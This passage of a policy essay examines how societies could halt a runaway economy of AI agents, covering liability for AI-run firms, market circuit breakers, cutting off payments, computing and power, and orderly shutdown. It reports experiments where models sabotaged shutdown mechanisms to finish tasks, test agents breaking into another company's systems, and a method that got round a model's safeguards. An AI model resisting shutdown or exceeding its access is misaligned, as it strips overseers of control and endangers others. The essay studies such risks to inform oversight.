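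If the people behind an agent cannot control it, a court could penalise the agent itself, but most legal systems allow lawsuits only against people or companies. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 also passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. The A-corp, an AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose, might avoid this obstacle because the company would be the legal person.

A victim could sue an A-corp in its own name, and the company could not argue, as an employer sometimes can about an employee, that one of its agents had exceeded its authority. Damages could influence the AI systems in charge even if those systems did not fear punishment or feel guilt, as long as they recognised that a company with less money can do less.

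An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Arbel and colleagues favour this limit partly because it would attract people to A-corps, and so to the registry that makes them traceable. They also think it pointless to punish an owner who could not have prevented the harm. Owners would still be personally liable if they ordered the wrongful act, negligently created a dangerous system or gave the company too little capital. Legislators could abolish the limit if it worked badly.

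If A-corps have limited liability, the problem of the judgment-proof firm returns, because an owner could set up a hundred A-corps with assets of 4 each. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, and they point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would gain little by doing so, while an owner who expects a large claim could gain a great deal. In the example, requiring each A-corp to hold at least 10 in capital would work better, if officials could estimate the possible harm in advance.

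The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime and to move to whichever jurisdiction regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make registration a condition of access to American customers and to computing power.

Even if the AI-run company is solvent and stays put, it will respond to the incentives the law actually creates. If victims recover 40 per cent of a harm of 10, the company will go ahead for a gain of 5 because it expects to pay only 4. A human manager might hold back out of decency or fear of publicity. A system that cares only about the company's resources would probably find such gaps between harm and damages more reliably than people do, so legal personality makes it more urgent to set damages correctly.

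### Harm that no court can repair

If a production web used up the oxygen, as in Critch's story, there would be no court to award damages and no one to receive them. Liability gives a company no reason to avoid a disaster that it expects to destroy the courts too. Liability would also be a weaker deterrent to smaller catastrophes, because the losses could exceed everything the companies own.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them. The court would award the victim's losses and add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. Suppose that each year a practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion a year, so punitive damages of $10 billion for each minor accident would make the company's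 expected payment equal that loss.

No one could calculate the figures this precisely in a real case, and expert witnesses' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, so Congress or the states might have to provide for larger payments in some other form. The method also works only if a similar but minor accident happens before the disaster. If an agent empties a customer's account, people learn something useful about the risks of agents that handle money, but nothing about the risks to farmland.

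Slow harm may also have no obvious claimant. If a practice costs each of 100 million people $5, the total is $500 million, yet nobody will hire a lawyer over $5. People also have limited time to sue. Under the European Union's directive, they must do so within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

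Governments can sue on behalf of the public. American states did this in the 1990s to recover what they had spent treating smokers, and in 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. But the states sued decades after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies raised their prices and went on selling cigarettes. The states also had hospital bills for a known disease as evidence, and someone who sued over people's declining influence on the economy would have nothing comparable.

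Charging for an activity before it causes harm avoids many of these problems. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to pay directly for activities that burden others, such as using a disproportionate amount of computing power. In one of their examples, an agent that adds text to a shared database pays a high fee if 95 per cent of the text repeats what is already there, because the repetition makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate.

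In the fifty-firm example, a charge of 10 at the outset deters every firm. It requires no victim, lawsuit or proof of fault, and the firm with assets of 4 cannot take its gain and avoid paying for the harm. But officials have to set the charge without knowing how much harm will follow. A charge of 4 would deter no firm, while a charge of 40 would also stop a practice that was worth 30 to a firm and did harm of 10.

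Such a charge is easiest to set for a resource that people already measure. The town could put a meter on every company's well and raise the price of water as the level fell. It would not need to know which companies belonged to a web, or whose robots the steel had gone into.

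## Automatic halts and delays in markets

A charge that rises as the water in the town's wells falls still lets a company pump as much as it can pay for. A circuit breaker would stop the pumps once the water fell to a set level, without a court or official having to act first. Most of the evidence about such rules comes from stock and futures exchanges, where automated traders already deal with one another faster than people can follow.

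### How a circuit breaker works

To set up a circuit breaker, an exchange chooses a quantity to measure, a limit, a response and a condition for restarting. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the breaker for the whole American stock market. This breaker measures how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. At 7 per cent all the exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes, and at 13 per cent they do so again. At 20 per cent they close for the day. After each 15-minute halt, auctions match the waiting orders, and normal trading resumes whether or not anyone has found out why prices fell.

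Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade. Besides price swings, these would monitor how fast the number of deals between agents is rising, whether one group of agents is taking over a resource, and how quickly agents are creating new tools. The market's software could first raise fees for particular fast-moving agents or limit how many requests they can send. After a serious breach, it would pause all non-essential activity by agents. In an emergency, the operator could also disable risky functions, such as tools that agents use to modify themselves.

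Their restart rule is stricter than an exchange's. After a halt, the market resumes full operation only when analysts have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This is safer if the trade really is harmful, but if analysts cannot explain the anomaly, they would have to keep the market shut while its users lost money. An exchange avoids this by reopening on schedule, which is fairly safe because a further fall will trigger the next limit.

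Reid and colleagues are concerned with agents that all react to the same signal. In one of their examples, an energy seller cuts its price slightly and many consumers' agents switch to it at once. The seller then raises its price, so the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how closely agents' actions coincide and pausing or slowing the market when they coincide too much. For a shared resource such as a reservoir, a limit would apply to the total that all agents take, and the operator would keep the limit secret so that agents could not plan around it. Companies could also cap the number of actions each of their own agents takes, though Reid and colleagues concede that the right thresholds are hard to determine.

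### The five-second pause of 2010

On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, although their combined holdings changed by only about 200. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but here the traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. The algorithm still sold faster as the volume rose.

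At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule paused the E-mini market for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) says the rule is meant to prevent an avalanche of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let buyers return. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the staff of two American regulators, CFTC and SEC (2010), also said in a presentation that month that the rebound began with the pause.

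One episode cannot prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. The recovery therefore did not depend on finding and stopping the seller. The pause applied to every trader in that market at once, so no rival could take a stopped trader's place.

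The five-second pause applied to only one contract, however. The trouble moved on to individual shares, as SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes. Many firms had switched off their trading systems, and some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The market-wide circuit breaker of the time required the Dow Jones index to fall by at least 10 per cent, and it did not fall that far. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

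### Limits adopted after the crash

Soon after the crash, American exchanges introduced pauses for individual stocks, which they began replacing in 2013 with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. For most large stocks, trades must stay within 5 per cent of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The present limits for the market-wide circuit breaker were also set after the crash.

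Halting one stock can make others harder to price. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) describes a morning when prices fell sharply around the opening. A new automatic system paused trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 stocks and funds. Some funds were paused while the shares they owned kept trading, and the reverse also happened, which made it hard for traders to tell what a fund was worth. A market of AI agents would have many more such connections. If a circuit breaker paused the sale of steel but not of ore, mines might keep digging ore that no one was ordering any more.

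The general breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were exchanges and bodies the exchanges had chosen to consult, including large trading firms, so they were judging a system they ran or used. On three of the four days the index closed down by more than the 7 per cent that had triggered the halt, and on 16 March it closed down 12 per cent. These further falls do not mean the breaker failed, because investors had good reason to think companies were worth less. A halt gives people time to find a sensible price, but it cannot remove the cause of the fall.

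### Limits on the trader as well as the market

On 1 August 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server began sending unintended orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

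Pauses for individual stocks already existed, but most of the 154 stocks did not move far enough to trigger one. The danger was in Knight's own accounts, and its software did not stop the orders when the account collecting the unwanted shares passed the firm's $2 million limit. Staff had to find the fault themselves while the losses mounted, and at one point they made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

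An experiment with AI agents supports this. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a position in a stock and a fake news headline, and all three sold the whole position. They then put hundreds of agents that behaved this way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, and the Limit Up-Limit Down pause did not start in any of 300 such runs. Each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle, so a rule that requires a price to be stuck for 15 seconds may be too slow.

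Trading agents also did damage without an attacker. In a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010, 400 agents whose language model sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Two other controls removed both effects: a switch that froze an agent's orders without consulting the model, and a limit on losses that the model could not override. But Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described such a switch. Seven of the designs came with code, none of which enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model.

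These results come from a simulation in which hundreds of agents made nearly the same decision, which is close to the worst case. The controls that worked are part of each agent, so each owner has to install them, and an owner whose agent stops early may miss a profit. An exchange could require all its traders to use them. *CrashGym* (2026), another simulator for AI agents, includes two different remedies: reducing traders' borrowed positions before a shock, and keeping a standing offer to buy when others withdraw. Both studies simulate financial markets, so neither tests a circuit breaker in an economy where agents mine, build and manufacture.

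### Rushing to act before a halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index crossed both limits. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

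The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to act before a halt and so push the price toward the limit. Someone who might have waited until the afternoon to sell will sell now if the market may be closed by then. The Chinese limits made this especially likely because, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day. In the United States, it takes a further fall of six points to trigger even a second short halt. But investors also had other reasons to sell. They were worried about the currency and the economy, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The Shanghai index lost more than a fifth of its value in January, although the breaker was not in force for most of the month.

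Research on the magnet effect is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limits how far each share's price can move in a day. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to show that a breaker can make prices more volatile and so make its own limit more likely to be reached. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that American trading pauses for individual stocks tended to break price trends and helped traders find the right price, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

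AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can calculate how close a limit is and act within milliseconds. Keeping the limit secret, as Reid and colleagues suggest for shared resources, would make that calculation harder. But a company with thousands of agents might still discover the limit by trial and error, and the public could not check whether the limit was sensible or whether the operator applied it fairly.

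The same rush could happen outside finance. In the earlier example of a district that can spare 50,000 hectares of farmland, companies that know about the limit have a reason to buy land before they need it. The district would then reach its limit sooner, and people would have less time to notice what was happening. Officials could reduce the problem by also limiting sales to 500 hectares a month. Companies would still compete for each month's quota, but the total would last at least 100 months.

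### Slowing every trade a little

A deliberate delay applies all the time, so no one has to choose a limit that triggers it. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, makes the best-known proposal. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so the first trader to react to news gets the trade, even if the lead is a millionth of a second. Under the proposal, exchanges would instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. Traders who reacted within the same interval would compete on price.

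"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" examines the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, and a fund that follows the same index. When the price of one moves, a fast trader can profit by trading the other before its price catches up. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on each hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily to be faster than one another. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. This is Critch's control loop on a small scale, since any firm that didn't pay for faster trading would have lost trades to one that did.

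Suppose one trader is a millisecond faster than another. When orders go through one at a time, the faster trader is always first to trade on news. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the lead matters only if news arrives during the last millisecond before an auction, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. In general, the chance that the lead matters is the lead divided by the interval between auctions.

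This reasoning could apply to a production web, where companies prefer automated partners partly because they close deals faster. Suppose a company run by people needs three days to answer an offer and an automated one needs a minute. An auction every tenth of a second would not help the slower company. If buyers could award large contracts only once a week, the slower company would miss the next auction about 43 per cent of the time (three days in seven). With an auction every 30 days, it would miss only about 10 per cent. The interval has to be long compared with the time people need, and such a wait would be a serious burden on a hospital that has run out of supplies. Even a monthly auction would remove only the advantage of speed, so an automated company that was also cheaper would still win.

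Exchanges have more experience with speed bumps, which delay orders without grouping them. The effect of a delay depends on who is exempt from it. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update certain resting orders before a faster trader can exploit their old prices. Edwin Hu, then an economist at the SEC, found no sign that this delay had harmed the wider market when IEX became a full exchange in 2016. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds that exempted some of the traders who post prices. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found that the exempt traders did better but that trading costs rose across the market.

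Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to give regulators and other agents time to respond. They expect this to damp feedback loops like the one among the energy sellers, but a badly designed delay could amplify them. If 100,000 agents see a price cut and their orders all take effect exactly an hour later, the seller still gets 100,000 new customers at once, all responding to an hour-old price. Spreading the orders randomly over the hour would be better. About 28 customers would then arrive each second, and the seller could adjust its price before most of them had switched. This would help only if the remaining agents could still cancel their orders.

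A small tax on each interaction would also slow agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest one to discourage agents from bombarding others with offers and requests, but warn that it has risks and disadvantages. If the tax were one cent, an agent that made a million offers to win one contract would pay $10,000. A company that made a single offer for a steelworks would pay only one cent, so the tax would do little against large transfers of resources.

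### Where a production web differs from a stock market

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues treat the 2010 flash crash as a warning that a similar collapse among AI agents could spill over into the wider economy. A circuit breaker is a natural defence against such a collapse, but a production web would be booming for most of its life, with low prices and no panic to trigger a halt.

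A breaker could instead measure growth, for example by pausing agents' trade whenever its value doubled within a day. The factory-building factories in version 1d of Critch's story would probably trigger it almost at once. A web that grew by 20 per cent a month would never trigger it, although it would be nine times as large after a year. A daily limit low enough to catch that web would be about 0.6 per cent, and ordinary trade varies by more than that from day to day. An operator could compare whole years, but officials would then have time to order a stop themselves, so an automatic rule's speed would add little.

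A limit based on the level of something people need, such as the water in a well, would avoid this problem because it works at any rate of growth. A government could also adopt the limit years in advance, so that no one would have to argue against cheap goods when the water ran low. The government could still repeal the limit, just as China abandoned its stock-market circuit breaker after four days.

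Financial markets also have someone who can halt trading. CME could pause the E-mini because every E-mini trade went through its computers. But Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared marketplaces, software registries and identity services. The operators have no forum for agreeing on a joint halt, and it is unclear whether an operator that ordered one would have legal protection from the businesses it interrupted. A circuit breaker in one marketplace would cover little of the web, and companies could move their trade to another marketplace.

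The E-mini recovered because some investors thought the contracts were worth more than the current price, and the five-second pause gave them time to buy. No similar group would step in during a pause in trade between a mine, a steelworks and a robot factory. Each company would have the same reason to trade afterwards as before, so the pause would be useful only if people used it to change something.

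Stopping physical production is also harder than stopping a futures market. If a steelworks shuts down without preparation, metal can solidify in the furnace and ruin it. Tomašev and colleagues want operators to track tasks that agents have passed on to others, so that a halt reaches those tasks too. They also want operators to have a safe procedure for resuming. They would exempt essential activity from a general pause, but much of a web's activity may be essential once people depend on it for food and power.

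A circuit breaker would be most useful in version 1d, where the process is too fast for governments and its growth is abrupt enough to measure. But the organisations in this version run on code without managers, so an exchange operator could not pause them from outside. CoinMart would have to build the breaker into its currency and bargaining software before releasing them. Since the software is free, other developers could try to remove the breaker.

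In versions 1a and 1b, the companies leave the banks for digital currencies, so a breaker that relied on bank payments would lose its data just as the trade became dangerous. In version 1c, the payments stay in the banking system, so the banks could measure the trade and pause it. But because the growth is gradual, the breaker would need a limit on the total value of trade between automated companies or on the resources they use. A country that imposed such a limit would lose some of the business that countries in 1c are competing to attract.

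## Cutting off payments, computing and power

Companies that leave one marketplace for another still have to pay each other, rent computers and draw electricity. A fairly small number of businesses provide these services to almost everyone. If a government ordered those providers to stop serving automated companies, nobody would have to prove which company had emptied a town's wells. The order would also affect any rival that tried to take over a stopped firm's business, because the rival would need the same services.

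Courts have used such central suppliers before. Perez describes the *Google Spain* case of 2014, in which a man complained that Google still linked to a twelve-year-old newspaper notice about him. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled that, under certain conditions, search engines must remove such links from searches for a person's name, even if the original page is lawful. An order to one company can therefore limit access to material on many websites. The drawback is that Google has to weigh each person's privacy against the public's interest in the information. A bank or cloud company that had to cut off harmful automated trade would face similar decisions, usually with less information.

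### Four supplies and their substitutes

Payments are quick to stop but fairly easy to replace. A bank can freeze an account within minutes. Visa and Mastercard run the main card networks in most countries outside China, and SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between more than 11,000 institutions. In 2022 the European Union had SWIFT disconnect several Russian banks, and Visa and Mastercard suspended their business in Russia. Russians could still use their cards at home because the country had built its own system for domestic card payments. Automated companies that mostly bought from one another could manage with even less, such as a shared record of who owed what. A payment ban would hurt them mainly when they bought from people, who want money they can spend elsewhere.

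Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have roughly 60 per cent of the world market for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet. Each can close a customer's account about as fast as a bank can. If only one of them does so, the customer can move to another, to a smaller provider or to its own machines. An order to all three at once would be much harder to avoid, especially for a company that needs thousands of specialised processors.

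The supply of those processors is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies have responded by making their own, and smugglers have brought restricted chips into the country.

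A ban on sales also leaves existing chips running. If a web's chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, the web would still have 60 per cent of its computing capacity two years after the last delivery. Perez discusses proposals for chips that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their licence. Such chips would stop much sooner, but existing chips lack this feature.

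A grid operator usually has a local monopoly and can disconnect a site in seconds. Electricity has no substitute, but a company can generate its own. Data centres already keep backup generators, and the production web in Critch's story includes utilities. Cutting the power also affects everyone else who relies on the site, which might include a hospital.

The earlier formula for closing firms shows why shared supplies are attractive despite these substitutes. Let k be the share of a web's transactions that a cut-off reaches, and s the share of those that substitutes rescue. The reinvestment ratio then becomes:

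R(1 − k(1 − s))

If the web grows by 20 per cent a round (R = 1.2) and the cut-off reaches 80 per cent of its transactions, the web shrinks unless substitutes replace more than about 79 per cent of those transactions. When a government closed 30 per cent of the firms, the web survived if rivals took over more than about 44 per cent of the lost business. A payment ban might still fail, because if substitutes replaced 90 per cent of the blocked transactions (s = 0.9), the web would grow by about 10 per cent a round. If they replaced only 20 per cent (s = 0.2), which is more plausible for electricity, the growth ratio would fall to 0.43.

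### What a stop requires

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping look like an engineering problem. He asks four questions about any stop:

1. What can people stop, how quickly and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it?
3. What evidence justifies doing so?
4. Whose knowledge counts in the decision?

A production web has no single stop button like the one on an escalator, which anyone may press in an emergency. A bank, a cloud company and a utility could each stop part of the web, but no official has authority over all three. The danger is also harder to recognize than on an escalator, because the evidence lies in the total effect of many lawful trades. Residents see the water falling, banks see the payments and the companies see the orders. Perez finds that AI laws rely mainly on what the companies know.

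In June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released a model called Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it or Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated way round the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method. Anthropic clearly had the means to cut off access, but the two sides disagreed about who should decide whether to do so, on what evidence and with whose expertise.

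A cloud company that could not tell a robot factory's agents from a hospital's would have to serve both or cut off both. Reliable agent identifiers would make it possible to order the company to cut off only the factory's agents.

### Six places to halt an AI system

An AI agent combines a model, which produces instructions, with an ordinary program that carries them out. The two often run on different companies' computers. Perez lists six places where people could halt such a system, but halting it at any one of them leaves something running.

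| Site | Who usually controls it | What may continue after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The program's connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The program, which may try another tool or route |
| The server that runs the program | The company using the agent, or a cloud operator | The model, and any copy of the program that someone starts elsewhere |
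| The servers that run the model | The model's provider | The program and the requests it has already sent |
| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Chips that companies already own, since export controls cover only their purchase |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

Suppose the steelmaker's agent has already ordered a month's supply of ore when the provider shuts off the agent's model. The mine still ships the ore and the bank still makes the scheduled payments. Shutting down the program's server would not cancel the shipment or the payments either, so officials would also have to contact the mine and the bank. If they cut the power first, they might destroy the logs that list the outstanding orders.

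The lower sites have the advantage of not depending on the agent's cooperation. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. The experimenters had designed those situations to provoke resistance, and in a benchmark of more ordinary situations the rate was about 16 per cent. But a model can act only through the program that runs it, which people can stop by revoking a password or closing an account.

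Reid and colleagues show where one organisation's power to do this ends. They sort systems of agents into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can halt them all.
- Under federated governance, several organisations agree on common rules, as in a marketplace. Each controls only its own agents, so a wider halt depends on the shared rules.
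- In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority exists. An organisation can stop its own agents and refuse to deal with others, but it cannot stop theirs.

A production web would operate mostly in federated and open environments, but its agents would still need electricity and processors. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of businesses in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents with one another, so most could still stop their own systems. A company can quickly lose that ability, though, because it enters an open environment by deciding to operate there.

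In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A defender can therefore stop an attack before anyone knows who is responsible. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the intrusion gave it a clear reason to act. A bank handling lawful payments for a harmful automated process would have less reason to intervene, because it would see no intrusion and would earn fees from the payments.

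### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied past cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his categories. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

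In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In the other 241, the company responsible withdrew its system in 76 cases, a government agency ordered a stop in 58, a court ordered one in 41, and an automatic cut-off inside the system stopped it in 32. Platforms and cloud providers stopped the system in the remaining 34, less than 3 per cent of all the incidents, so there is little experience of using shared suppliers to stop harmful systems.

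Perez found no incident that would have been impossible to stop even in principle. Nobody stopped the system in 972 cases. Somebody could have done so in 340 of them, but in the other 632 either the technology or the legal authority was missing. Among those 632, the legal authority was missing in 128 of the 139 cases of economic harm, and the technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases where the system acted largely on its own.

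A production web would fit both descriptions, so the study does not show which would be missing. Of those 30 systems, 23 were vehicles or robots, which have little in common with purchasing software. The figure for economic harms is probably the better guide, but it depends partly on Perez's choice to classify harms from faked content as legal gaps, although reliable technical screening for such content does not exist either.

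The 80 per cent figure also has limitations. The database contains only reported incidents, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete, such as when a shopping centre took its security robots out of use days after one had hit a child. A late withdrawal would still be valuable in a process that lasts for years.

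The coding was uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

### Who may order a stop

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. Three of those seven, in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for halting a system while it is running. None of the forty covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

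The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but it gives no public authority the power to press it. A business that uses such a system must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but it cannot stop others from using it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and no institution coordinates them.

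Suppliers could cooperate voluntarily. Security companies, internet service providers and the registries that manage website names did so to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in 2008. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Suppliers would be less eager to help stop a production web, because it would be their customer, whereas Conficker threatened the customers of the companies that fought it.

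Perez therefore proposes an emergency power over cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. A public agency could order them to interrupt specified activity to avert serious and imminent harm. Before putting an AI system into use, all the companies involved in running it would have to agree on a plan for stopping it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is narrower. After an incident, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give orders to the companies that operate an AI system, but not to their computing suppliers.

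An attack on a power station would meet the condition of imminent harm more easily than a slow production web, which might not meet it until people already depended on the companies involved.

### Software that no one can switch off

Some software has no operator that a government could give orders to. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. The programs pool users' digital money so that outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had used it to launder billions of dollars, including money that North Korean hackers had stolen.

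In 2020 the developers had given up their ability to change the core programs, so they could not have switched them off. The sanctions instead affected the software's users and companies that dealt with it. Americans could no longer lawfully use it, a website removed copies of its code, and the issuer of a dollar-backed digital currency froze coins at the listed addresses. Use fell sharply, but the programs kept running and some people still used them.

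In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs. The law allowed the Treasury to block property in which foreigners had an interest, and the court held that programs nobody can change, own or control are not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Congress could write a broader law, but the software would still have no operator.

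A government could likewise cut off the self-running organisations in version 1d of Critch's story from banks and law-abiding businesses without being able to stop their code. But unlike Tornado Cash, which only moves digital money, these organisations build houses and factories. They would need land, materials and electricity, which people could withhold even if the software kept running.

### When people depend on the process

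The main objection to cutting off supplies is that it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If a town depends on automated companies for food, water and jobs, cutting the companies' power would also harm the town. Officials would be reluctant to carry out such a threat, so it would do little to deter the companies.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that essential institutions that share the same models and infrastructure can fail together. They also argue that relying on AI may gradually weaken people's ability to make their own decisions, though they would call this loss permanent only if people had no realistic way to reverse it. Other ways of supplying food and water therefore keep people alive during a shutdown and leave them free to order one.

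Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that provide most of a country's drinking water. Even after people halted the agent, the plants would take days to recover. Israel already depends on desalination in this way, and in early September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of its desalination capacity.

### Ordered shutdown

Shutdown procedures at chemical plants offer a partial answer, because these plants can also be dangerous to stop. Cutting the power during a reaction can cause an explosion or release poisonous gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. In the United States, even when a court halts dangerous work, the law provides for it to end "in a safe and orderly manner".

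A shutdown can also be dangerous after it appears complete. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil stood overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions required. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and as the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting the engine down was a reasonable response to the locomotive fire, but the train also needed enough hand brakes set to hold it.

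An ordered shutdown of a production web could begin with factories that serve only other factories and leave water and food until last. Suppose a town uses 100 million litres of water a day, with 80 million from automated companies and 20 million from its own wells. People need at least 50 million for drinking, cooking and hospitals, and the town can add 1 million litres a day to its own capacity.

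If officials cut off the companies completely, the town falls 30 million litres short of its minimum on the first day. It takes 30 days to reach the minimum, with a total shortfall of 465 million litres. If officials instead cut the companies' supply to 30 million litres at once and then by another 1 million each day, the town never falls below the minimum. This stops more than 60 per cent of the companies' supply on the first day and the rest within 30 days.

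This plan works only if somebody keeps the companies' remaining pumps running. The companies might refuse to run them, or nobody else might know how. Officials would also have to cut electricity to the factories but not to the pumps, which is difficult if both use the same connection or software.

### Fallbacks and rehearsal

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while AI is interrupted, enough, for example, to treat urgent cases, authorise payments or supply water. This is much cheaper than keeping a complete replacement ready. The town would need extra wells supplying 30 million litres a day to meet the minimum, compared with 80 million to replace everything the companies supply. Perez would also require the agency that orders a stop to keep a way of working without the systems it might stop.

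Even a good fallback can fail if people hesitate to use it. Perez reports that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of the unstable landing approaches they are supposed to abandon. In February 2026, people in a station near Boston walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The second case may have gone better by chance, but it suggests that people need to know about a stop before an emergency.

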